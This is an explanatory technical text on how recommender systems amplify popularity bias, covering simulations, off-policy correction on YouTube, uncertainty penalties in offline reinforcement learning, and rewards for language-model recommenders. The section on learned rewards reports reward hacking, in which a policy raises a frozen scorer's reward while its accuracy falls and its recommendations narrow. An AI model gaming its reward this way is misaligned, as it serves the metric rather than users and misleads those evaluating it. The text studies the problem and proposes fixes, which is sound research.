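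Recommendations can push people towards the same items even if nobody knows what others have chosen. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each consumed one new item per round. To choose it, users multiplied their estimate of each item's value by a factor that was smaller for items further down the recommended list. An item in second place counted for 57% of its estimated value, and one in tenth place for 16%.

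Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. One ranked items by how many users had consumed them. Another used the items' attributes, a third used the choices of a user's social contacts, and a fourth used matrix factorisation. The last two were benchmarks, one that recommended items at random and an "ideal" one that had access to every user's true preferences.

The confounder in this simulation is the users' preferences, not popularity. Preferences influence both present choices and the past choices that the system bases its recommendations on. The system therefore cannot separate the effect of a user's taste on a choice from the effect of the recommendation.

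In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. Users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but soon returned to its level. In the other version, the recommenders trained after ten rounds and then retrained in each of the next 90, using all the data so far. Every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did. This gap grew with continued retraining, without a matching gain in the value users got. Users who got less value also tended to make choices closer to those of the user most similar to them. Matrix factorisation and the attribute-based recommender made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation distributed consumption more unequally across items.

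The simulation supports the claim that acting on biased estimates makes the bias worse, and it suggests that frequent retraining is part of the cause. It provides no evidence that popularity attracts clicks, because the simulated users never saw how popular the items were.

The result also depends partly on how users are paired for comparison. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with whoever looked most similar in the recommender's own representation, then measured how much their choices overlapped. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and paired users by their true preferences instead. With the original pairing, the rebuilt simulation matched Chaney and colleagues' results. Changing the pairing altered one line of code out of hundreds but reversed the conclusion for two recommenders. Matrix factorisation and the attribute-based recommender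 now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

This is probably because a recommender gives similar lists to users it represents as similar, so pairing such users favours a high overlap. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random. Again, every recommender except the random one raised the overlap above the ideal level, and the popularity-based recommender raised it most. This result is safer to rely on because it does not depend on how a researcher decides which users are similar.

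### When popularity is a sign of quality

A serious objection to all this is that many items are popular because they are good, so a click prompted by popularity is not necessarily a mistake. Zhang and colleagues accept that popularity can reflect quality, and warn that removing every trace of it would hold back high-quality items. Following the crowd can also be rational when others know more. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who chooses a busy restaurant. People may also enjoy something partly because others know it. Salganik and Watts point out that listening to the same music gives friends and even strangers common ground.

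In *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how popularity relates to ratings on Amazon, Douban and other sites. They divided items into 30 groups by popularity. In many datasets, the more popular groups had higher average ratings, but in a considerable number of others the correlation was weak or negative. They then followed individual items over time and found that, for a large proportion, ratings were lower when the item had attracted many users in the previous half-year.

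Their explanation is that people who follow the crowd end up with things that suit them less. That would be consistent with the argument that clicks on popular items overstate how well those items suit users. But advertising and recommendations also bring a fashionable film to people outside its usual audience, which could lower its ratings even if nobody were following the crowd. The analysis also left out items with very uncertain correlations, so it may overstate how common the pattern is.

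Popularity is a poor guide to quality if some items are too much easier to discover than others. In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) measure popularity by the number of positive ratings, which depends on how many people would like an item, how many of them discover it, and how many of those decide to rate it. Suppose 60% of users would like a documentary, but only 5% of those have found and rated it, so it has positive ratings from 3% of users. If 20% would like a prank clip and 30% of those have found and rated it, the clip has positive ratings from 6% of users and ranks higher.

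Cañamares and Castells identify conditions under which recommending popular items is safe and others under which it is worse than recommending at random. They also find that the share of an item's ratings that are positive is often a better guide than the number of ratings. In the example, the documentary's share of positive ratings would not fall merely because few people had discovered it.

Even when popularity carries information about quality, relying on it too much can destroy that information. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated repeated choices among 1,000 items with random qualities between 0 and 1. Each choice depended on popularity with probability β and otherwise on quality. In popularity-based choices, the probability of choosing the item with popularity rank $r$ was proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$.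 The tenth-ranked item is therefore a tenth as likely to be chosen as the top item at α = 1, and a thousandth as likely at α = 3.

The average quality of the chosen items was about 0.67 when all choices depended on quality and 0.5, no better than choosing at random, when all depended on popularity. With α below 1 or equal to 3, any reliance on popularity lowered the average. Some reliance helped only around α = 1, where the best share of popularity-based choices was about 30%. If choices are spread widely over the ranking, popularity adds little but noise. If they concentrate on the top, items that were lucky early on stay there. The model assumes quality is the same for everyone, so the result does not cover items that suit a few people very well.

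An undeserved lead can also disappear. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could happen if enough people choose the better option even though it is less popular. Their choices make it more popular, others follow, and eventually it takes the lead. The music market made such a recovery possible because every song remained available. A recommender that stops showing the better video prevents this recovery, because even users who don't follow popularity then have little chance to choose that video.

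Popularity is purely a confounder when it comes from something unrelated to the item's appeal, such as a lucky start or a prominent place on the home screen, and then increases both exposure and clicks. It is a sign of quality when people choose independently and have an equal chance of seeing every item, as in the independent group of the music market. Most logs contain both kinds of popularity. For example, a good video attracts clicks, so the system shows it more, and some of the later clicks come from people who would have ignored the video had it been obscure.

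One way to separate these effects is to follow the same item as its popularity changes. If its quality stays constant, a click rate that rises and falls with popularity suggests that popularity itself affects clicks. In the two-video example, popularity explains the ten-point difference between popular and unpopular weeks, while appeal explains the six-point difference between the videos at equal popularity. But appeal can also change over time. A Christmas film becomes more popular every December because more people want to watch it then, and a recommender that treated this rise only as crowd-following would show the film too little.

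## How learning from logs turns popularity into a narrow policy

A click predictor and an offline reinforcement learner train on the same logs, so both can treat an item's popularity as evidence that it suits the user. Offline reinforcement learning adds two sources of popularity bias. Items that earlier recommenders showed more often appear more often in the logs, so the policy learns more from them and can reproduce that pattern of exposure. Conservatism, the standard protection against errors about rarely shown items, can also favour popular items that suit the user no better than others.

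### Inherited exposure

The REINFORCE algorithm trains a policy without first estimating the value of each item. After each recommendation, it raises the probability of that item in proportion to the reward that followed. This works if the policy itself chose the recommendations, but if an earlier system chose them, an item also gains probability because that system showed it often.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with ten imaginary items. Item $i$ always earns a reward of $i$, regardless of the user or earlier recommendations, so the ideal policy always shows item 10. The logging policy shows worse items more often. It shows item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, which is 18.2% for item 1 and 1.8% for item 10.

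Write $\beta_i$ for the logging probability of item $i$, $r_i$ for its reward and $\pi_i$ for its probability under the new policy. In a large log, item $i$ turns up with frequency $\beta_i$, and each appearance raises its probability with a strength of $r_i$. Without a correction, REINFORCE therefore maximises

$$\sum_i \beta_i r_i \log \pi_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so one item can gain only at the expense of others. Moving a little probability to item $i$ raises the sum at a rate of $\beta_i r_i / \pi_i$. At the maximum this rate is the same for every item, since otherwise moving some probability would raise the sum further. Each $\pi_i$ is therefore proportional to $\beta_i r_i$:

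$$\pi_i = \frac{\beta_i r_i}{\sum_j \beta_j r_j} = \frac{i(11-i)}{220}$$

The best and worst items each get 10/220, or about 4.5%. Items 5 and 6 get the most, 30/220 (13.6%) each. The average reward is 5.5, the same as from choosing randomly among the ten items.

The correction multiplies each logged example by $\pi_i/\beta_i$. The logging probabilities cancel, and the algorithm now maximises the average reward, $\sum_i \pi_i r_i$. An item's score rises while its reward is above the policy's current average. If all items start with equal probability, the average is 5.5, so the scores of items 6 to 10 rise. As the average climbs, it passes the rewards of items 6 to 9 in turn, until only item 10's score is still rising.

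No reweighting could reveal item 10's reward if the logging policy had never shown the item. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate what the correction can do when they write that it finds the best policy regardless of how the data came about.

Under this formula, the uncorrected policy inherits the old exposure, which is weaker than a Matthew effect, where popular items gain share because they are already popular. If all ten rewards were equal, the policy would copy the old exposure exactly, and no item's share would grow. When rewards are unequal and each new policy produces the next log, repeated retraining helps the best item. Item 10's share would rise from 4.5% to 8.3% and then 12.6%, and it would take the lead after the seventh training.

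This slow recovery requires the system to pick items at random according to their probabilities. A system that always showed the top-scoring item would pick item 5 or 6 after the first training, and all later logs would contain only that item. In Chen and colleagues' live tests on YouTube, random sampling from the policy did not significantly change viewing time. Training on the resulting data raised viewing time by 0.07%, although only 5% of users received sampled recommendations.

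### What a cap on the weights gives up

In the ten-item example, the weight on a display of item 10 approaches 55 as the new policy settles on that item. Engineers usually cap weights this large, and the cap affects exactly the items that the logging policy rarely showed and the new policy favours.

| Policy | Share of best item | Share of worst item | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.8% | 18.2% | 4.0 |
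| Trained without correction | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| Trained with full correction | 100% | 0% | 10.0 |
| Correction capped at 20 | 40% | 0% | 9.4 |
| Correction capped at 0.5 | 4.8% | 0% | 5.7 |

With a cap of 20, item 9 gets the remaining 60%, because the logging policy showed it twice as often as item 10. With a cap of 0.5, training eliminates the worst item but otherwise produces almost the same policy as it would without a correction.

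A live system also has to estimate the propensities. Many recommenders contributed to YouTube's logs, including some that Chen and colleagues did not control, so nobody could record the probability of each recommendation. Chen and colleagues trained a second output of their network to estimate the probability that this mixture of systems would show a given video, and divided by that estimate.

Even a perfect estimate would correct only how much each logged response counts, not the response itself. If popularity adds ten percentage points to a video's click rate, those ten points are part of $r_i$, and the corrected policy is still optimized for them. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that "off-policy" means only that one rule produced the data and another is under study. Whether the result has a causal meaning depends on further assumptions.

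### The live test on YouTube

The live test changed one of the many models that select candidate videos for YouTube's home page and the panel beside each video. A separate ranking model then chooses among the candidates. The reward combined a user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours. The control version weighted logged examples by reward alone, while the test version also applied the correction.

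The share of nominations from outside the top ranks nearly tripled. Chen and colleagues present this as a remedy for a "rich get richer" effect, but they ranked the videos by how often the control model nominated them. A test model that concentrated on a small set of videos outside those top ranks would also have raised the share. The result shows that the corrected model repeated its predecessor's choices much less, but not how evenly it spread its nominations or how much the ranking model changed what people saw.

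Viewing time did not change significantly, and the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%. Chen and colleagues take the rise as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more. But if people watched more videos in about the same time, they spent slightly less time on each, perhaps because they gave up on videos sooner.

### From one best item to a page of good ones

The full correction removes the inherited exposure in the ten-item example, but the resulting policy only ever shows one item, whereas the flawed policy showed all ten. In a second simulation, Chen and colleagues let the system recommend two items at a time. One item had a reward of 10, another had 9, and the other eight had 1 each. The logging policy showed all ten equally often, so there was no unequal exposure to inherit. The standard correction still put almost all the probability on the top item and no longer distinguished the good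 second item from the eight poor ones.

Their solution, the top-K correction, maximises reward from items that appear anywhere on the page. If the system fills the page with $K$ independent draws and removes duplicates, the chance that an item appears is

$$\alpha = 1 - (1-\pi)^K$$

Training with α in place of π multiplies each weight by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$. For $K = 16$, the value YouTube used, this factor is 13.8 for an item with a probability of 1%, 0.56 at 20%, and almost zero at 50%. Training therefore raises a good item's probability quickly until it is likely to be on the page, then barely raises it further, which leaves some probability for other items. In the two-item example, the ideal probabilities are 10/19 (53%) for the best item and 9/19 (47%) for the second. The simulated policy also gave the second item a substantial share.

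The top-K correction makes room for good items but doesn't account for whether they resemble each other. It assumes that a user responds to at most one item on the page and that an item's expected return does not depend on the others. If the two best videos are nearly identical prank clips, the policy will put both on the page.

In a live comparison with the standard correction, the top-K version raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. In a later test, changing $K = 16$ to $K = 1$, which turns the method back into the standard correction, reduced viewing time by 0.66%. Relaxing the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 also reduced viewing time, by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that without a tight cap, the policy can overfit to a few logged recommendations that happened to earn high rewards.

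### Correcting a whole session

The weight in Chen and colleagues' system covers only the current recommendation, but the reward credited to that recommendation also depends on what the system showed next, which the old policy also chose. In July 2026, Matveev and colleagues reported a correction for music sessions that multiplies up to ten probability ratios, one for the current track and the others for the tracks that follow.

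They compared policies by estimating the reward per session from logged responses and a user model's predictions. The estimate was 0.613 without a correction, 0.625 with one ratio and 0.631 with ten. Fifteen ratios brought no further gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first ratio, which corrects the current recommendation.

Matveev and colleagues capped the product of the ratios at 0.5. A track whose probability the new policy has doubled then gets no more weight than one whose probability it has halved. Weights like these can reduce the influence of choices that the new policy makes less often, but they can do little to correct for how rarely a track was recommended in the past. The ten-item calculation is too simple to predict the size of this effect in a large catalogue.

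Their results with other caps point in the same direction, though. The policy placed 30.9% of the logged recommendations among its own top 100 tracks with a cap of 0.5 and 28.1% with a cap of 10, so the looser cap let it move further from the log. The estimated reward was 0.631 with both caps. The experiments used only recorded data and did not measure the popularity of the recommended tracks, so they cannot show whether the longer correction reduces popularity bias.

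Correction also works less well when the relevant responses are rare. In *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), correction improved the prediction of clicks but not of purchases on a measure that gives less weight to frequent items. The paper attributes the difference to the small number of purchases, which makes the corrected training signal very noisy. Correction did not improve results on a standard ranking measure, which is unsurprising because such measures give credit for predicting what users chose from the old system's recommendations.

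### Why rarely shown items look too good

*Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* (2023) observes that capping the weights can be seen as a form of pessimism, because it accepts some bias to avoid overrating an action. Methods that estimate the value of each item need pessimism even more, because of the optimiser's curse. Even if the estimates are right on average, anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, because its lead is probably partly luck.

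Suppose a platform has shown one popular video 10,000 times, with a true click rate of 15%, and 100 obscure videos 20 times each, all with a true click rate of 10%. The popular video's estimated click rate will be very close to 15%. Any one obscure video has about a 4% chance of getting five or more clicks in 20 displays. But there are 100 of them, so the chance that at least one has an observed click rate of 25% or more is almost 99%. A recommender that ranks videos by these raw rates will almost certainly choose an obscure video over the better popular one.

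Over many rounds, the Bellman equation spreads the error, because an overrated video also inflates the estimated value of whatever leads to it. Training against a user model has a similar weakness, because the policy can try millions of simulated recommendations and settle on those the model overrates most.

A live system that overestimated an obscure video's appeal would soon correct the mistake, because it would show the video and record few clicks. Online learners can therefore be optimistic about untested items. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) contrasts this with the offline setting, where the learner has "only one shot" and should be pessimistic. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, also stress that offline training collects no new data to correct a model's mistakes.

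Overestimation on its own does not favour popular items. If anything, it favours obscure ones, because their estimates vary the most.

### How the penalty favours popular items

MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, p(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the user model's prediction, $p$ measures how uncertain that prediction is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and see how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce.

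Yu and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough to cover the model's errors, the predicted return after the penalty never exceeds the true return, so the policy can no longer gain from overestimates. They also prove that the learned policy's return falls short of any other policy's by at most twice λ times that other policy's accumulated uncertainty. The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that stays close to the log, but it may do much worse than one that recommends many rarely shown items, because such a policy has a high accumulated uncertainty.

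Popularity affects $p$ even though it is not a term in the formula. As a rule of thumb, the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a video with 100 times as many displays has about a tenth of the uncertainty. If the model predicts the same reward for two videos, the one displayed more often ranks first because its penalty is smaller.

Penalising uncertainty can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.60 for a popular video, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.70 for an obscure one, with an uncertainty of 0.30. If the penalty is λ times the uncertainty and λ = 0.5, the penalised rewards are 0.59 and 0.55, so the policy picks the popular video. If the prediction of 0.70 was right, users miss the better video. Because the policy doesn't show it, the next log will add no evidence about it.

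Gao and colleagues (2023) applied this penalty to recommendation. Their measure of uncertainty includes both gaps in the data and natural variation in users' responses. A video that half its viewers finish and half abandon immediately can therefore receive a large penalty even if the platform has shown it a million times. This puts videos that divide their audience at a disadvantage, unless the user model can distinguish the two groups of viewers.

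Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty by varying λ on KuaiRec, a dataset from Kuaishou. In its test portion, 1,411 users had watched essentially all of 3,327 videos, so the researchers could look up the response to almost any recommendation. The reward was the share of the video that the user watched. As λ increased, both the reward per round and the share of recommendations from the most popular categories (majority category domination) rose.

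The same pattern appears in their main comparison of two policies trained against the same user model, one with the penalty and one without. The second dataset, KuaiRand, also comes from Kuaishou and uses clicks as the reward. Sessions ended after 30 rounds, or earlier if the policy repeated a category too soon.

| | KuaiRec, no penalty | KuaiRec, penalty | KuaiRand, no penalty | KuaiRand, penalty |
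|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per round | 0.770 | 0.892 | 0.431 | 0.437 |
| Majority category domination | 36.2% | 47.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| Rounds per session | 15.6 | 12.8 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| Cumulative reward | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

On KuaiRec, the penalty led the policy to choose videos that users watched for longer, as intended. The policy also chose more videos from popular categories, and sessions became shorter. Cumulative reward fell, but the drop was small compared with its variation during training. On KuaiRand, the penalty had little effect.

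The higher reward per round also means that the move towards popular categories worked in the short run. Users watched more of each video, as expected if popularity partly reflects quality. The harm came from repetition. Even with the penalty, the policy drew less than half of its recommendations from the dominant categories, which supply 80% of the items in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty shifts a policy towards popular categories, but not that it gives them a larger share than they had in the training data.

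BCQ, another conservative method, learns directly from the logs and rejects choices that are unlikely there. Its results were more extreme: it drew 99.8% of its KuaiRand recommendations from the dominant categories, and its sessions lasted two rounds. Gao and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which discourages the policy from leading users into situations where the logged recommendations had little variety.

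### Whether a long horizon narrows recommendations by itself

Neither mechanism requires the system to plan ahead. In the ten-item simulation, no recommendation affects the next, and the penalty would favour well-known videos even if a session had only one round. Maximising reward over many rounds could also make recommendations narrower on its own. Whether it does depends on how users respond to repetition and whether the training data or the user model reflects that response.

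If a user's responses never depend on earlier recommendations, the horizon makes no difference, because the best choice now is also the best choice in every later round. A policy trained with a discount factor of 0.99 will therefore recommend the same thing as one trained with a discount factor of 0. Both will repeat the user's favourite category indefinitely because of the assumption that users never tire of it.

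If users do tire of repetition, a policy that looks ahead will favour variety. Suppose that a prank clip earns 1 and a cooking video 0.8, and that the commuter has time for ten videos but leaves after two in a row from the same category. A policy that maximises only the next reward shows two prank clips and earns 2, while one that alternates earns 9. Looking one video further ahead is enough to find the better policy. After the first prank clip, a second earns 1 and ends the session, while a cooking video followed by a prank clip earns 0.8 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. The cooking video is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.2.

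A long horizon can also favour a narrow feed if interest grows with exposure, as it did with the guitar lessons in the earlier three-round example.

Gao and colleagues' simulated users do tire, and with them, policies that considered future rewards made far more varied recommendations. UCB, a method that considers only immediate rewards, drew 81% of its KuaiRec recommendations from the dominant categories, and its sessions lasted 4.2 rounds. The unpenalised many-round policy, with the same kind of user model, drew 36% from those categories, and its sessions lasted 15.6 rounds. On KuaiRand, the shares were 79% and 31%. The two methods also differ in how they learn, so the horizon may not explain the whole gap. Training one policy with several discount factors, and changing nothing else, would isolate the horizon's effect.

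Planning over many rounds did not by itself prevent narrow recommendations or short sessions. CRR, another many-round method that learns directly from logs, drew 87% of its KuaiRec recommendations from the dominant categories, and its sessions lasted only 4.7 rounds. Gao and colleagues explain that the logs are too sparse for such methods to learn what ends a session, whereas a user model can generate as many practice sessions as training requires.

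The value of variety also depended on how many past rounds the simulated users' exit rule covered. When it covered only one, other policies trained against a user model could earn more reward than Gao and colleagues' variety-seeking method. Their method earned more than the others when the rule covered more than three rounds.

There is one indirect way in which a longer horizon can narrow recommendations. An error about the next state affects all the rewards that follow, so planning further ahead calls for more caution. In one version of Yu and colleagues' proof, with rewards of at most 1, the penalty strength that guarantees safety is

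$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 0.67 at γ = 0.4, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. A designer who used this formula to set the penalty weight λ would penalise rarely shown items much more heavily in a system built for the long term. In practice, researchers usually choose λ by trial. Gao and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100 and settled on 0.05 or less for the uncertainty penalty in their own method.

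In their tests, users' boredom came from an exit rule that the researchers wrote. The user model itself had learned only fixed interests from the logs. If a platform trained a policy against such a model without adding a similar rule, training would not penalize repetition, and even a discount factor of 0.99 would create no incentive to vary recommendations.

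## When a learned reward carries popularity into the policy

Reweighting logged choices and penalising uncertainty both take the reward as given. But the reward often comes from another model, which may score some items highly for nearly every user. A policy trained on those scores can then recommend those items to nearly everyone, even if the scoring model would rank different items first for different users. The clearest evidence comes from language models adapted as recommenders.

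### From predicting the next item to earning a reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a special symbol. To turn it into a generative recommender, engineers give every item an identifier made of tokens and train the model to generate the identifier of the item a user will choose next. An atomic ID is a single token reserved for one item. A semantic ID is a short sequence of codes that goes from general to specific, so a guitar lesson might have codes for music, instruments and guitar. An algorithm derives the actual codes from item descriptions, and they need not match human categories. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses three codes with 256 possible values each, which allows almost 17 million combinations.

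Training usually has two stages. Supervised training raises the probability of the item each user actually chose next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates several candidates for the same history and receives a reward for each. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each candidate with the rest of its group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

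Here $r_k$ is the reward of candidate $k$ and $G$ is the number of candidates. The algorithm makes candidates with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the supervised model, discourages large changes.

The simplest reward is 1 for the item the user chose next and 0 for anything else, but most of the policy's attempts earn 0. *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (Ding, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that, early in training, 80–90% of training examples had no correct item among the candidates. When every candidate in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group.

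Engineers can score the misses with a conventional recommender. They train it on the same histories, freeze it, and use its score for each candidate as the reward. It works much like a user model but scores one recommendation at a time, so the experiments below involve no planning over many rounds. This helps isolate the effect of the reward.

Early trials of the frozen recommender's score as a reward went badly. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, compared it with the hit-or-miss reward on Amazon data about industrial products. The right item was among the top ten in 17% of test cases with the hit-or-miss reward, but in only 9% with the recommender's score. The score also kept rising during training while accuracy fell, a typical sign of reward hacking, in which a policy earns more reward without doing its job better. Kong and colleagues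 also saw accuracy drop and suspected reward hacking. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) lists imperfect rewards from such "teacher" models among the obstacles to using these algorithms for recommendation.

### Splitting the score in two

Li, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, looked for the part of the score that causes the trouble. They split it as follows:

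$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

The item mean $m(i)$ is the average score of item $i$ across many users' histories. The residual $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is user $u$'s score for the item minus that average. Li and colleagues estimated the means from 4,000 histories and then trained the same language model on different rewards.

They used Amazon data on beauty products (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and sports products (19,679 users and 10,052 items). The frozen scorer was SASRec, a standard model that predicts the next item from the sequence of earlier ones. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next item appears among the ten recommendations. These are the results with semantic IDs, averaged over three training runs:

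| Reward | Beauty: distinct top-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: distinct top-ranked items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model only) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Hit or miss, with a ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| Frozen score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item mean only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
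| Score minus item mean (centring) | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Centred and rescaled (standardisation) | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Training on the frozen score cut the number of distinct top-ranked items by 36% on Beauty and 80% on Sports. Random rewards changed almost nothing, so the reinforcement learning procedure does not cause the drop by itself. The hit-or-miss reward did not reproduce the drop either, but that run used a higher learning rate, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. Training on the item mean alone left 32 distinct top-ranked items across more than 15,000 Beauty users.

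On Beauty, the hit rate barely changed when the frozen score narrowed the recommendations, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the narrowing. Accuracy also shifted between users in ways that the average doesn't show. Among users whose next item was moderately popular, the hit rate fell from 3.46% to 3.15% on Beauty and from 1.23% to 0.54% on Sports.

### How a personal scorer teaches an impersonal policy

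The scorer, SASRec, personalizes its rankings. When it ranked the catalogue for the Beauty users, it put 3,407 different items first, far more than any of the language models did. Its hit rate was 6.95%, compared with 1.30% when every user got the same list, ordered by item means.

The personal part can get lost. For example, suppose the policy generates the same three videos for a guitar fan and a chess fan.

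| | Prank clip | Guitar lesson | Chess video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the guitar fan | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Score for the chess fan | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Item mean | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sum of $A_k$ over both users, frozen score | +0.93 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Sum of $A_k$ over both users, item mean removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scorer ranks the guitar lesson first for one user and the chess video first for the other. But the prank clip scores above the group average for both, so both users' examples push its probability up. The pushes on the other two videos partly cancel, leaving a small negative sum. A policy that does not yet distinguish between the two users will therefore gradually favour the prank clip.

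A policy that could tell them apart would earn 6 per recommendation instead of 5, so the narrow policy is not the best one under the frozen score, but it is easier to learn. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but a higher learning rate did not solve the problem in their experiments. With atomic IDs on Beauty, raising it about thirtyfold reduced the number of distinct top-ranked items from 776 to 482.

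The policy also earns rewards only for candidates it generates, whereas the scorer ranks the whole catalogue. If the policy never generates the guitar lesson, the lesson's high score cannot influence training.

When Li and colleagues made the KL penalty ten times as strong, the number of distinct top-ranked items rose only from 837 to 847 on Beauty and from 169 to 192 on Sports. One probable reason is that the penalty was still small. In a run with atomic IDs, the policy's divergence from the supervised model was 0.47. At the stronger setting, the penalty for a divergence of that size is about 0.005, while the values of $A_k$ are typically around 1. A much larger penalty would keep the policy close to the supervised model, but it would limit personal improvements as well as impersonal ones.

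Standardising each user's scores separately didn't reliably help either, leaving 699 distinct top-ranked items on Beauty and 205 on Sports. This is unsurprising, because subtracting the same number from all of one user's scores preserves the prank clip's lead over the chess video for the guitar fan. GRPO already makes such a subtraction within each group.

### Centring and standardisation

Centring subtracts each item's mean from its score. In the example, the prank clip then scores 0 with both users, and the guitar lesson scores 2.5 with the guitar fan and −2.5 with the chess fan. The policy can then gain reward only by distinguishing between the two users.

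Centring leaves one inequality in place. If an item's scores vary widely between users, it can still earn very high rewards from some of them. Standardisation therefore also divides the residual by a measure of how widely the item's scores vary:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\varepsilon(u,i)}{\max(\sigma_i,\, s)}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of item $i$'s scores across the sampled histories, and the floor $s$ prevents division by a number close to zero. Standardisation made the largest difference on Sports, where it produced 9.8 times as many distinct top-ranked items as the uncorrected score. With centring alone, Sports still had fewer distinct top-ranked items than before reinforcement learning, so the item mean is not the only cause of narrowing.

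Compared with the uncorrected score, centring and standardisation both raised the hit rate in three of the four combinations of dataset and identifier. On Beauty with semantic IDs, centring lowered it by 0.3 percentage points and standardisation by 0.25. With each of three other scorers in place of SASRec, training on the raw score again reduced the number of distinct top-ranked items, and both corrections increased it.

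Removing only half the item mean may be a better compromise. On Beauty with semantic IDs, this left 1,349 distinct top-ranked items and a hit rate of 8.50%, both close to the figures before reinforcement learning. A few items account for much of the problem, since correcting only the 1% with the highest means recovered 27% to 44% of the improvement from full centring across the four combinations.

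### Item mean is related to popularity but not the same

Popular items tend to have high means, but popularity, measured by the logarithm of the number of interactions, accounts for only part of the variation in item means (38% on Beauty and 67% on Sports). A high mean can also reflect quality or a quirk of the scorer. Centring removes all of these, so it cannot separate deserved popularity from the kind that confounds exposure and clicks.

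On Beauty, compared with the uncorrected score, standardisation raised the hit rate from 3.2% to 4.0% for users whose next item had middling popularity, but lowered it from 15.6% to 14.2% for users whose next item was among the most popular. A test on past purchases cannot show how many of those lost hits reflected taste rather than popularity.

Li and colleagues also penalised popularity directly, subtracting up to 3 points from the score depending on an item's popularity rank. On Beauty, this gave 1,377 distinct top-ranked items and a hit rate of 8.52%. That is less variety than centring achieved, but it avoided centring's loss of accuracy. On Sports, the penalty gave 349 distinct items, about half as many as centring.

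### A reward that helped unpopular items

Reinforcement learning can also reduce popularity bias. Ding and colleagues trained a system called RISER on Amazon data about games. For the least popular 80% of items, its hit rate was 126% higher than that of a model with only supervised training. Its score on a related measure, which gives more credit for placing the right item near the top, was 185% higher.

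The reward explains part of the difference. RISER gets a positive reward if it generates the item the user chose next and a negative one otherwise. The policy therefore gets no reward for a best-seller's moderate appeal to everybody, and recommending one brings a negative reward whenever the user chose something else.

A hit-or-miss reward can be split into an item mean and a residual, like the frozen score. If the reward is 1 or 0 and 1% of users choose a certain item next, that item's mean is 0.01 and a hit adds a residual of 0.99. The mean still reflects popularity, but it is tiny compared with the reward for correctly predicting a particular user's choice.

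Such a reward has its own bias towards popular items, because the policy can learn only from the hits it makes. Suppose the policy draws 16 candidates independently. The chance of at least one hit is 56% if it gives the correct item a 5% probability, as it might for a popular item, but only 8% if it gives the correct item a 0.5% probability. RISER addresses this by also learning from groups of candidates that contain no hit, training the model to prefer the item the user chose over each wrong candidate. It also removes duplicate candidates and limits updates to tokens that are already likely and well rewarded.

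Because of these additions, the results can't be credited to the reward alone. For unpopular items, Ding and colleagues compared the full system only with supervised training. Plain GRPO with the same kind of reward was unstable and quickly concentrated its probability on a few outputs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a hit-or-miss reward increased variety on the Beauty dataset but slightly reduced it on Sports. The hit rate on unpopular items also doesn't measure how evenly a system distributes exposure.

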